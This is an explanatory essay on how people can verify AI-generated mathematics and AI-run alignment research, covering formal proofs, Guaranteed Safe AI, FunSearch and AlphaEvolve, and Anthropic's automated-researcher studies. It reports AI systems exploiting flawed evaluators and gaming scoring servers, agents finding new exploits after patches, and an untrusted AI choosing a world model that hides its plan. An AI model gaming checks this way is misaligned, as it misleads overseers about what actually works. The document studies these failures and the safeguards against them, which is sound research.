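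Even a faithful translation may leave people with a theorem they do not understand. NPR spoke to several mathematicians who thought OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof was right but had learned little from it. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Gómez-Serrano complained that the paper does not explain which parts are important and which are routine, though he thought it could help the field after serious rewriting.

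A much more extreme example came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had produced it with the company's model Claude. In an accompanying four-page note, he admitted that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out. He said that his own summary of them "might make zero sense", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*.

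The next day a group of independent mathematicians announced that several proof checkers had accepted every step. Understanding AI concluded that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had undiscovered bugs. This leaves out the possibility that the proved statement is not the Riemann hypothesis. A few days later, according to Hindustan Times, nobody outside Alpöge's team had yet reported checking whether it was. Maynard was nevertheless 98 or 99% certain that the proof was correct.

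The missing check should be small compared with the proof. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which takes a complex number s and returns another. The hypothesis is that if the function is zero at s, then s has real part ½, unless s is one of the known exceptions −2, −4, −6 and so on. Mathlib's definition of it is only a few lines long. The definition also excludes s = 1, where the zeta function has no value in ordinary mathematics but Lean must assign one. A specialist can read these lines, and the definitions behind them, without looking at the 17 million lines that follow. The Navier–Stokes statement takes more work, because it needs definitions of a solution, smoothness and finite energy.

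On the same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a 79-page paper with a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's, in which the fluid breaks down with no outside force. This is closer to what many people thought the original question was about, although the official wording allows a force. But readers cannot yet check the whole proof, because it depends on a numerical certificate that is still unreleased, according to the paper's repository.

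Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, wrote after the Riemann announcement that a proof and the understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things". The proof alone is enough for some purposes. Many published theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, and if the Lean proof is right, mathematicians can drop that assumption without knowing why the hypothesis is true. But almost nobody had doubted the hypothesis, and mathematicians wanted a proof mainly for ideas they could use elsewhere.

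The same applies to a theorem about AI. Suppose an AI proves that a certain training method always produces a model with some desirable property. Engineers who use exactly that method can rely on the theorem without understanding its proof. But if they want to change the method slightly, they need to know which of its features the proof depends on, or they have to ask for a new proof each time.

### What would a theorem about safety say?

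The Clay Institute published its problem statements in 2000, long before an AI could attempt them, so no AI influenced what counted as a solution. AI safety has no comparable list. Before anyone can check a proof that a network is safe, someone has to define "safe" as a mathematical property of the network.

For very simple networks and properties, this is manageable. Consider a network with one input x and the output

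f(x) = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1).

Suppose it counts as safe if its output always stays between 0 and 1. If x is at most 0, both terms are 0 and so is the output. If x is between 0 and 1, the second term is still 0 and the output is x. If x is greater than 1, the output is x − (x − 1), which is 1. These three cases cover infinitely many inputs, which testing could not do.

Each unit of the form max(0, …) can be on or off, so each one can double the number of cases. A network with 300 of these units could have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Many of these are impossible or can be handled together, but a proof has to establish that too.

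In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) looked for shorter proofs by first working out how a network functions. They trained small transformers, the type of network used in language models, to pick the largest number from a short list. The simplest way to prove such a network's accuracy is to run it on every possible list. For lists of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, this takes 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) runs. Testing every input is feasible for a network this small, but not for a language model.

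A shorter proof can use the fact that the network mostly attends to the largest number and copies it to the output. If the proof can bound how far each part of the network departs from this pattern, it guarantees a minimum accuracy without trying every list. The study tested 102 proof strategies on networks trained from 151 random starting points. The shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and a more accurate understanding gave better guarantees. The main obstacle was the part of each network's behaviour that fitted no pattern. A worst-case proof has to assume that these small deviations add up in the most harmful way, and in a larger network their total could make the guarantee worthless.

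The specification for these proofs was also easy to write, since everyone agrees which number in a list is the largest. Writing one for a language model is much harder. Whether an answer breaks a rule against helping anyone cause harm depends on the reader as well as the text, because the same explanation of a chemical reaction might help a student or a poisoner. There is also no accepted formula that is true of a network's weights exactly when the network is not scheming, and a proof assistant cannot work with such a property until someone supplies a formula for it.

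### Guaranteed Safe AI

One proposal is to prove things about the AI's effects on the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches with three components. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier provides a proof, or another auditable certificate, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. David Dalrymple set up Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, to develop the idea.

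In a strong version, the theorem to prove is roughly that, in every world the model allows, the probability that the AI violates the specification is at most ε, a small number chosen in advance. As when a kernel checks a proof from an untrusted prover, the certificate's validity does not depend on the AI's motives.

Suppose an AI controls the inlet of a water tank that holds 100 litres. It checks the level once a minute and closes the inlet if the level is 95 litres or more. In the world model, at most 2 litres can flow in per minute, and the specification is that the tank must never overflow. The proof is that, in the worst case, the level is just under 95 litres at one check and just under 97 at the next, when the AI closes the inlet.

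If the pipe can in fact deliver 10 litres a minute, the level could reach almost 105 and the tank would overflow, even though the proof contains no error. The system could also meet its specification and still make people ill if the water is contaminated, because the specification only covers overflowing. Critics of the proposal argue that most of the danger from advanced AI lies in errors like these in the world model and the specification, which a proof doesn't protect against. The danger is greater if an untrusted AI also writes the world model, since it could choose one in which its own plan looks harmless.

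The alignment researcher John Wentworth describes a general version of this worry in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*. He expects people who delegate alignment work to AI to get poor results because they don't understand what they want well enough to notice what is wrong with the work. In the comments, one reader suggests asking the AI for a proof along with its work, and another says this sounds like Dalrymple's agenda. In a further comment, someone imagines an AI that gives a shopper a purported proof that a certain fridge is the best choice for the shopper's long-term values. The shopper could follow every step and still be unable to tell whether the proof's assumptions about those values were correct. The commenter also argues that even for ordinary software, formally specifying what one wants often takes as much work as writing the program.

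Another participant replies that a sensible overseer would give a possibly misaligned AI only tasks whose results are easy to check. Supporters of Guaranteed Safe AI similarly argue that they can begin without a complete theory of human values, because a specification can cover a narrow system and a few definite harms. They add that people can read and dispute a world model more easily than a network's weights, and that the model can include cautious assumptions where the facts are uncertain. In the tank example, engineers unsure of the flow could allow for anything up to 4 litres a minute, and the level would still stay below 99. A monitor could also compare the real flow with the model and close the inlet when the two differ.

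This is a good answer for a water tank, and perhaps for an electricity grid, where engineers already have models they have tested for decades. It helps less with an AI that does alignment research, because the effects of its work depend on what people do after reading it, and nobody has a model of that good enough for a proof to mean much.

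## Discoveries accepted because a program can score them

For some research problems, people can write a short program that checks a proposed answer directly, without a formal proof or a model of the world. An AI can then propose any number of answers, and people can keep the ones that score well, regardless of how the AI found them. Google DeepMind built two systems that work this way, FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025), and both have found mathematical objects better than the best previously known.

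### The search loop

In both systems a language model writes programs, and an evaluator, which is ordinary code that people supply, scores what those programs produce:

```
database = {a simple starting program}
repeat until the budget runs out:
    parents = a few high-scoring programs from the database
    child   = a new program the model writes after seeing the parents
    score   = evaluate(the output of child)
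    if the output is valid, add child and its score to the database
return the highest-scoring program
```

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, by Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, describes FunSearch, which drew about a million programs from a language model chosen for its speed over better but slower ones. The model could be wrong most of the time, because programs that crashed, ran too long or gave invalid answers never entered the database. FunSearch kept several separate populations of programs so that the search would not settle too early on one idea. Every four hours it emptied the worse half of the populations and restarted each with the best program from a surviving one.

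### Checking a cap set by hand

FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets. A cap set is a collection of vectors with entries 0, 1 or 2 in which no three different vectors sum to zero. The entries are added modulo 3, so 1 + 2 = 0 and 2 + 2 = 1. Mathematicians want to find the largest cap set in each dimension, but they know its exact size only up to dimension 6.

In dimension 2, the vectors (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set. There are four ways to choose three of them:

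- (0,0) + (0,1) + (1,0) = (1,1)
- (0,0) + (0,1) + (1,1) = (1,2)
- (0,0) + (1,0) + (1,1) = (2,1)
- (0,1) + (1,0) + (1,1) = (2,2)

None of the sums is (0,0). In any dimension, the vectors that contain only 0s and 1s also form a cap set. Three such entries sum to 0 modulo 3 only if they are all equal, so three of these vectors sum to zero only if they are identical. In dimension 8, this simple construction gives a cap set of 2⁸ = 256 vectors.

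FunSearch found a cap set of 512 vectors in eight dimensions, where the previous record was 496. The language model wrote a function that gives each of the 6,561 possible vectors a priority, rather than listing the set itself. A fixed program written by people then went through the vectors from highest to lowest priority, adding each one that did not form a line with two already chosen.

A checker can verify the result by going through pairs of vectors instead of all 22 million or so triples, because any two vectors a and b leave only one candidate for the third, −(a + b). For (0,1) and (1,0), that candidate is (2,2), which is not in the small set above. The 512 vectors form 512 × 511 / 2 = 130,816 pairs. For each pair, the checker computes the third vector and looks for it in the set. If it never finds one, the set is a cap set. An ordinary computer can do this in about a second. Readers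 have to trust only the checker's few lines of code and the machine that runs them, not the language model or the program that generated the vectors, since anyone can check the finished list without running that program.

The check shows that a cap set of size 512 exists, but not that one of size 513 is impossible. Ruling that out would require a proof covering every larger set, because there are far too many to try individually.

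People also learned something from FunSearch's programs, which mathematicians have struggled to do with long machine proofs. While searching for a related kind of set, the team read one of the winning programs and noticed that it treated the coordinates highly symmetrically. They then restricted the search to symmetric sets, which made larger cases feasible. This raised the proven lower bound on how fast cap sets can grow, per added dimension, from a factor of 2.2180 to 2.2202. The best upper bound is 2.756, so most of the gap remains.

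### What AlphaEvolve found

AlphaEvolve uses the same loop with stronger models. It can change hundreds of lines across a whole file, while FunSearch evolved a single function of 10 to 20 lines, and it needs thousands of attempts rather than millions. AlphaEvolve often evolves a program that searches for an answer instead of one that constructs one directly, so one slow call to the language model can start a fast search through millions of candidates.

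Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) tried their system, AlphaEvolve, on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. One improvement was to the kissing number in 11 dimensions, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593, one more than the previous record. If the spheres have radius 1, a checker has to confirm that each centre is at distance 2 from the central sphere's centre and that no two centres are less than 2 apart, which takes 175,528 pairwise comparisons.

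The result that attracted the most attention was a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The usual method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying his method twice gives 49 for the 4×4 case.

These schemes are also easy to check. Two of Strassen's seven products are a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) and (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂. In their sum, the a₁₁b₂₂ terms cancel, leaving a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂, which is the top right entry of the answer. For a 4×4 scheme, a checker expands all 16 entries of the answer in the same way. Each entry could contain any of 256 products of an a with a b, so the checker compares 4,096 coefficients with the correct ones. AlphaEvolve's search used approximate decimals, and even a tiny error in a coefficient makes a scheme wrong, so the evaluator rounded every coefficient to the nearest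 whole or half number before testing the scheme.

A reader can independently confirm the 593 spheres and the 48 multiplications, but not the 20% success rate. In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025), Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, complained that DeepMind had published only the 13 problems on which AlphaEvolve set a record. He asked for the full list of problems attempted, along with the human time and computing power each attempt took.

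*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study, addresses part of this complaint. It reports the results for all 67 problems on which the team ran AlphaEvolve, including failures and problems they tried only briefly. AlphaEvolve again rediscovered the best known answer in most cases and improved on it in several.

### Evaluators that the search could fool

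The same study found that AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited faults in the evaluator instead of solving the problem, for example when a condition had to hold at infinitely many points but the evaluator tested only some of them.

Suppose the task is to find a function f that is never negative between 0 and 1 and has the smallest possible average there. The best possible average is 0. An evaluator checks that f(x) is not negative at x = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function f(x) = −sin²(10πx) equals 0 at all eleven points, so it passes. Between them it drops to −1, and its average is −½, which is below the true optimum. If the evaluator tested a hundred times as many points, a function that oscillates a hundred times as fast would still pass.

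A better evaluator would also use a limit L on how steep the function f can be. If the test points are a distance h apart, every x is within h/2 of one of them, so f can be at most Lh/2 lower at x than at that point. Requiring f to be at least Lh/2 at every test point guarantees that f is never negative. But the evaluator has to derive L from the function's formula, because estimating L from samples would bring back the original fault.

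AlphaEvolve can cheat in this way without scheming, because its loop keeps whatever scores highest. If an invalid answer can outscore every valid one, a long enough search will tend to find it. Georgiev and colleagues also saw the system exploit evaluators that relied on answers from cheap language models. The cap-set checker doesn't have this weakness because it examines every pair.

Even a valid score can reward the wrong thing. In some problems the search drifted towards trivial solutions, and people had to redesign the evaluator to avoid them. In others the score gave too little guidance. One problem is to arrange cylinders so that they all touch one another, and a score that counts touching pairs gives no credit for pairs that almost touch. The search did better when the score depended on the distances between the cylinders. A score that gives partial credit can safely guide the search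 if people accept only answers that pass a strict test.

The amount of human work varies. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed at most a few hours to set up a problem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts use AlphaEvolve, describes specialists who spent many months discovering hidden constraints and finding scores that led to valid solutions. Expert advice in the prompt also helped a great deal. On one geometric problem, AlphaEvolve found much better constructions as soon as someone told it they existed.

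### From examples to a general claim

An evaluator can test only finitely many cases, while mathematicians often want a result that holds in every case. For example, n² + n + 41 is prime for every integer n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it equals 41².

Georgiev and colleagues faced this gap with Kakeya sets, which contain a complete line in every direction. They work in a finite space whose coordinates are the whole numbers modulo a prime p, and the aim is to make the set as small as possible. AlphaEvolve wrote a program that builds such a set in three dimensions, and the evaluator scored it on many primes. Another Google system, Deep Think, then derived a formula for the size of the set when p leaves remainder 1 on division by 4:

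p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

For p = 5 this gives 53 of the 125 points, which matches a direct count of the set. Matches at several primes made the team more confident in Deep Think's proof. AlphaProof then formalized that proof in Lean, which proved the claim for every prime of this kind.

In four dimensions, the team had no exact formula to compare with the computed sizes, and the proof was too hard for AlphaProof, so people had to check it by hand.

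### Correct, new and important

A result can score well without being new. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder, Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, replied that "open" on his site means only that he does not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that Bloom had missed. Weil deleted his post. Checking the mathematics would not have exposed the mistake, because the announcement was wrong about whether the problems had already been solved.

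Romera-Paredes and colleagues argue that beating the best known result on an established open problem is a clear sign that a discovery is new and not remembered from the model's training data. This is good evidence when specialists have kept careful records, as they have for cap sets. But the argument also requires trusting the list of known results, and no evaluator can check whether that list is complete.

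The matrix result shows how much can depend on exactly what the record is for. *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result*, a post on a forum for users of the mathematics software Maple, points out that Shmuel Winograd had published a method in 1968 that also needs only 48 multiplications. It uses the identity

a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) − a₁a₂ − b₁b₂.

The last two products each involve only one of the matrices, so they can be reused for several entries of the answer. Together they take 16 multiplications, and the other products take 32. In 1970 Abraham Waksman reduced the total from 48 to 46.

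Winograd's identity holds only if b₂a₂ equals a₂b₂, which is true of numbers but generally false of matrices. This matters because small schemes are mainly used to multiply large matrices by treating blocks of them as single entries. Strassen's and AlphaEvolve's schemes work for blocks, but Winograd's does not. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge the older kind of method in a footnote, so their claim is defensible, but a reader who knows only that AlphaEvolve reduced the number of multiplications from 49 to 48 would be misled.

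There is also some doubt about who first found a scheme of the more useful kind, and rerunning the evaluator could not resolve it. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, mention that someone had announced a similar result earlier, while Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* credits AlphaEvolve with the first such scheme over the complex numbers.

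Whether the scheme is useful depends on more than its count of 48 multiplications. Davis objected that it uses complex numbers even when the matrices are real, and multiplying two complex numbers takes three real multiplications. Dumas and colleagues removed that problem the same month by converting the scheme into one with only rational coefficients. The scheme also requires many additions. The Maple post counts 1,264 in AlphaEvolve's original scheme and 318 in the equivalent version of Strassen's, before either is simplified. Maple generally uses the ordinary method, which is usually faster because it makes better use of memory.

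The number of multiplications needed to multiply two large N×N matrices grows roughly as N^2.7925 with AlphaEvolve's scheme and N^2.8074 with Strassen's. Theorists already had methods with an exponent of about 2.37, but these are too cumbersome to use. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) later used AlphaEvolve to help lower that exponent, which theorists care about more than the 4×4 record.

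Davis also doubted the importance of the kissing-number result. The proven upper limit in 11 dimensions is 868, so one more sphere narrows the range of possible values by 0.36%. He suspected that the earlier work, which had reached 592, would prove more fruitful because it developed general methods, though he stressed that he is not a mathematician. Georgiev and colleagues, however, report that two of AlphaEvolve's constructions inspired further papers by Terence Tao, one of the study's four authors. But they think the system is best at finding combinations of standard ideas that nobody had had time to try, and is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

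### Which alignment problems have such a scorer

In the successful cases, people wrote the scorer and settled on it before the final search, and it was exact and fast enough to run thousands of times. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* adds that the score should reward partial progress, which makes FunSearch poorly suited to finding proofs, where partial progress is hard to score. AlphaEvolve's developers also exclude problems that need experiments by hand.

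Some alignment problems meet these conditions. One is to find an image that looks almost identical to a photograph of a stop sign but is labeled as something else by a particular classifier. A program can measure the difference between the images and run the classifier once. Another is to improve the short proofs about small transformers that pick the largest number in a list. A program can check each proof and calculate the accuracy it guarantees. If the checker is sound, an AI cannot raise that guarantee above the network's true accuracy.

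Developers who want to deploy the classifier need to know that it has no flaw, and failing to find an image that exposes one does not show this. The short proofs give a guarantee, but so far only for tiny networks.

Researchers have no exact scorer for the questions that matter most about advanced systems, such as whether a model is scheming. They can only score a proxy, such as the model's answers on a deception benchmark. AlphaEvolve found the gaps between test points even in problems where mathematicians knew exactly what they wanted, and a deception benchmark is a much looser measure of honesty than those tests were of the mathematicians' goals.

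## Alignment experiments run by AI and scored by benchmarks

In 2026 Anthropic published two studies in which teams of agents built on its Claude models did alignment research. The agents proposed ways to train a language model, ran the experiments and shared what they learned, while a separate program scored the results. The program scored the April study's results against correct answers, but in the August study it had only proxies for behaviours such as deception, so the researchers put much of their effort into making those proxies hard to exploit.

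### Performance gap recovered

The April study is about supervising an AI that knows more than its supervisor. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proposed studying this with two language models, a weak one in place of the human and a strong one in place of the more capable AI. Researchers train the weak model, the teacher, on correct answers and then have it label new examples. The strong model, the student, learns from those labels, some of which are wrong. A second copy of the strong model learns from correct answers, and its performance is the ceiling for the student.

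Performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance from teacher to ceiling that the student covers:

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

Suppose the teacher answers 60% of test questions correctly, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 79.4%. The PGR is (79.4 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.97. A student at 64.6% would have a PGR of 0.23, and one that did worse than its teacher would have a negative PGR. Because the measure is relative, if the ceiling were 62%, a student at 61.94% would also have a PGR of 0.97, despite beating its teacher by less than two percentage points.

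A student could learn to copy its teacher's mistakes. Burns and colleagues hoped it would instead use abilities it already had, and to some extent it did. GPT-4, trained on labels from a model at the level of the much older GPT-2, typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks. It recovered nearly 80% when the researchers also rewarded it for confidence in its own predictions.

### Nine agents and one number

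In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6. The teacher model had 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. The main task for teacher and student was to pick the better of two chat replies. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, started from a vague direction suggested by people, and could read the other agents' findings and code. The researchers removed the correct answers from the sandboxes. An agent sent its student's predictions to a remote server, which held the answers and returned a PGR.

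Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of at most 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of agent time at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

One of their other methods, with a PGR of 0.78, corrects the teacher's labels before the student learns from them. It estimates how reliable the teacher is on each kind of example and combines this with the student's own first impression. Suppose the teacher is right 80% of the time on some kind of example and prefers reply A, but the student's first impression gives A only a 10% chance of being better. The combined probability that A is better is

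(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.31,

so the corrected label favours reply B.

The researchers then tried two of the agents' methods on mathematics and code, where the task is to judge whether a solution is correct. They could adjust the settings but not the methods. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still double the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's untrained guesses, which were much weaker on code.

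A trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system produced a gain of 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's announcement describes the method in this trial as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the label-correction method, so the trial did not test the method that reached 0.97. They attribute the failure to the model's first impressions being too weak to correct anything. In the example above, a first impression of 50% would give a combined probability of 80%, the same as the teacher's alone. The researchers tried only one way of asking the model for its preferences and suspect that a better one would help.

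The agents also gamed the scoring in ways that none of the researchers had predicted, and found new ways after the researchers patched the environment. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries. More worryingly, some methods that exploited accidental patterns in the mathematics and code data also did well on a second set of test questions, which the researchers had included to catch methods that don't generalise. The mathematics questions in this set came from a different source, and the code questions were harder problems from the same source. Wen and colleagues concluded that future work should test the agents' ideas on entirely new datasets.

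There is a related reason for some caution about the 0.97. The agents never trained on the test questions, but they could submit as often as they liked and saw a score each time, so the test data guided their search. The transfer results are better evidence that the best method is useful elsewhere, though they are weaker on code than on chat.

Calculating PGR also requires knowing the correct answers. The experiment is meant to imitate people supervising an AI on questions they can't answer, but in that situation nobody could train the ceiling model or calculate the score. Burns and colleagues point out two further differences. Today's models have been trained on a great deal of human-level work, which may make human-level ability easier to draw out than superhuman ability. A human supervisor's errors may also be easier for future student models to imitate than a small model's errors are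 for current ones. A high PGR therefore shows that a method works on particular models and data, and extending that result to human supervisors requires an argument by analogy.

### Ten failures measured by proxies

Most alignment problems have no answer key of this kind, but many have public benchmarks. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) described an agent that adjusted a model's training data to reduce failures such as sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users when they are wrong. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) extended the idea to ten failures and let the agents invent their own training methods.

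For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on one graphics processor, saw the score and tried again. They were not allowed to train it on answers written by Claude or any larger model. Otherwise a method could succeed by copying a better-behaved model, which would not help align a model more advanced than any existing one.

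The score for each benchmark has the same form as PGR, except that a perfect mark replaces the ceiling:

share of gap closed = (score − starting score) / (1 − starting score)

Each failure had three to five benchmarks for the agents to improve on, and the overall score was the geometric mean of the shares of the gaps closed. With three benchmarks, that is the cube root of the product of the shares. If a method closes 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 of the gaps, the ordinary average is 0.47 and the geometric mean is 0.34. If the last share drops to zero, the ordinary average only falls to 0.43, but the geometric mean falls to zero.

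The winning methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. These figures are from the first version of the study, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*:

| Failure | Behaviour tested | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a proxy for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Stating something the model knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
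| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in data the model is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape what the model writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information improperly | 57% |
| Power seeking | Taking harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
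| Hallucination | Making claims that a given source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The agents' winning method for reducing deception trains the model to give the same answer under pressure that it gives to a neutral question. Training only on false statements might teach the model to contradict everything, so the method also includes nearly identical prompts in which the statement is true and the model should agree.

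### What each safeguard is for

Chen and colleagues chose the benchmarks before the agents began. They read about 25 examples and 25 model responses from each to check that the answers were right and that the questions provoked the intended behaviour. The study therefore still relies heavily on human judgement, but people made those judgements before the agents had any results to present persuasively.

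In the April study the agents submitted predictions, but here they had to hand over the trained model, which a separate evaluator ran on questions the agents never saw. So nobody had to trust an agent's report of its own score, or its claim that the predictions came from the model it described. The geometric mean helps prevent a more ordinary mistake, trusting a good average that hides a benchmark where nothing improved.

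Before each training run, the agent had to write a short paper explaining why its method should work, how it would build the data and what settings it would use. The paper contained no results. The system froze the text and later published it unchanged alongside the score. Without this step, readers would have to trust an explanation that the agent could have invented after seeing the result. A frozen paper could still misdescribe the code, so another Claude model compared the two and rejected any method where they differed materially. Readers therefore still have to trust an AI system for this check.

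The agents knew the names of the benchmarks they were trying to improve on, so they could have found methods that worked only on those. To check for this, the researchers hid one more benchmark for each failure in a separate user account that the agents' processes had no permission to read, so secrecy did not depend on the agents following a rule. On all ten failures, the top method on the agents' own leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark.

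Chen and colleagues also tested how much the variety of benchmarks matters. They had a team of agents improve a model on a single prompt-injection benchmark. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but only 2.0% on a second and −11.9% on a third, where the model got worse. It closed 69.4% on the benchmark that the main study keeps hidden for prompt injection, so it would have passed the hidden test. Only the other two benchmarks exposed its weakness. A good score on one hidden benchmark is useful evidence that a method generalises, but it can mask a large failure.

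The researchers repeated the experiment on jailbreaks with three larger teams, each working on a different benchmark. All three winners improved on their own benchmark, but on three unseen benchmarks the average change was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1.

Each hidden benchmark is deliberately limited to testing the same mechanism as the benchmarks the agents knew about, in a new setting. For deception, that mechanism is lying under pressure. Lying because someone instructs the model to is a different mechanism, which the hidden benchmark isn't meant to detect.

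### Audits and larger models

Fixed test questions may miss what happens in a real conversation, so the researchers also used Petri, an automated auditing tool. An auditor, which is a Claude model, invents a scenario designed to provoke the failure and talks to the model being tested for one, three or five turns. A judge, also a Claude model, then rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most harmful. Petri makes the results less dependent on the benchmarks' format, but people must now trust the auditor and the judge.

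The researchers used the hidden benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to audit. They did not use Petri to choose anything, so it was the cleaner test in the main experiments. Models trained with the chosen methods behaved better than the untrained models for almost every failure and conversation length.

But a higher benchmark score did not always mean a better audit result. For two failures, Chen and colleagues audited four methods from different places in the ranking. On prompt injection, the untrained model's harm rating was 8.7. A method near the middle of the ranking reduced it to 2.5, and the winner reduced it slightly further, to 2.1. On deception, the untrained model's rating was 7.5. The middle method reduced it to 5.4 and the winner to 5.7, but the difference between the two methods is within the margin of error. A method near the bottom raised the deception rating to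 8.1, even though its benchmark score had risen slightly.

One possible explanation is that the benchmarks stop tracking what Petri measures once a model does fairly well on them. These small models may also be close to the best behaviour they can manage, or the audit rating may keep improving too slowly for such a small experiment to detect. Chen and colleagues don't claim to know which explanation is right, but the deception result is a reason not to assume that the model at the top of a leaderboard is the safest one available.

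They also retrained larger models with the chosen methods, to check whether success on one small model would generalize. The improvement on the hidden benchmarks carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The largest had 14 billion parameters, so the result offers limited reassurance about the biggest systems.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 proposed methods from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety, all of whom had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. The proposals covered seven of the ten failures. Each researcher had up to eight hours to propose a method under the same rules as the agents. The team then implemented each method and trained the model three times with different random starting points.

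The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while six human ideas closed 20% on average. This comparison overstates the agents' advantage because it uses the best method from each run of agents but the average human idea. Claude's best method for deception did only 20% better than the best human one, and both centered on making the model's answers consistent under pressure.

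Chen and colleagues say they do not treat the agents' and researchers' results as a direct comparison. The agents saw their scores and could try again, while the researchers could not revise an idea after submitting it. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, which biases it upwards. The scoring probably made a single attempt especially hard, because a method scores zero if it fails to improve even one benchmark or does too much damage to the model's abilities. An agent can fix such a problem on its next attempt. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero.

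The paper also acknowledges that researchers at leading AI companies might have had better incentives, more resources and more time. The experiment supports the claim that agents with feedback can find better-scoring methods than experienced people with one attempt. It provides little evidence of how the same people would do with 48 hours and a leaderboard.

### A trial on an early Claude Opus 4.8

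In the main experiments, a strong AI improved much weaker ones. Developers would eventually want a weaker AI to improve a stronger one, so Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. This version had received some initial training with alignment-relevant data, but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 could design training data but not new training methods, and it had to address all ten failures together.

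The agent tried more than 50 solutions over about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the safety gap as measured by Petri. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

In this trial the agent worked to improve the Petri score, whereas nobody used Petri to select methods in the main experiments. The 65% is therefore the best of many attempts at the same audit, and no separate test confirmed it. The comparison also covers only the ten failures, while Anthropic's production training has to prepare a model for far more. Anthropic describes the winning solution as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure, but that comparison would be fair only if both achieved the same thing.

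The successor was also only slightly more capable than the agent. Sonnet 5 scores 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and the early Opus 4.8 scores 158. The trial shows that a slightly weaker model can do useful alignment training on a slightly stronger one, under supervision and on failures that people already know how to measure.

### What a passing score leaves out

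Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly lowered a model's scores on three tests, which covered general knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions. They counted a drop as significant only if the confidence intervals for the original and trained models' scores didn't overlap. Suppose the original model gets 70% of 200 questions right and the trained model gets 60%. Their 95% confidence intervals run from about 64% to 76% and from about 53% to 67%. These overlap, so the method passes despite a fall of ten percentage points.

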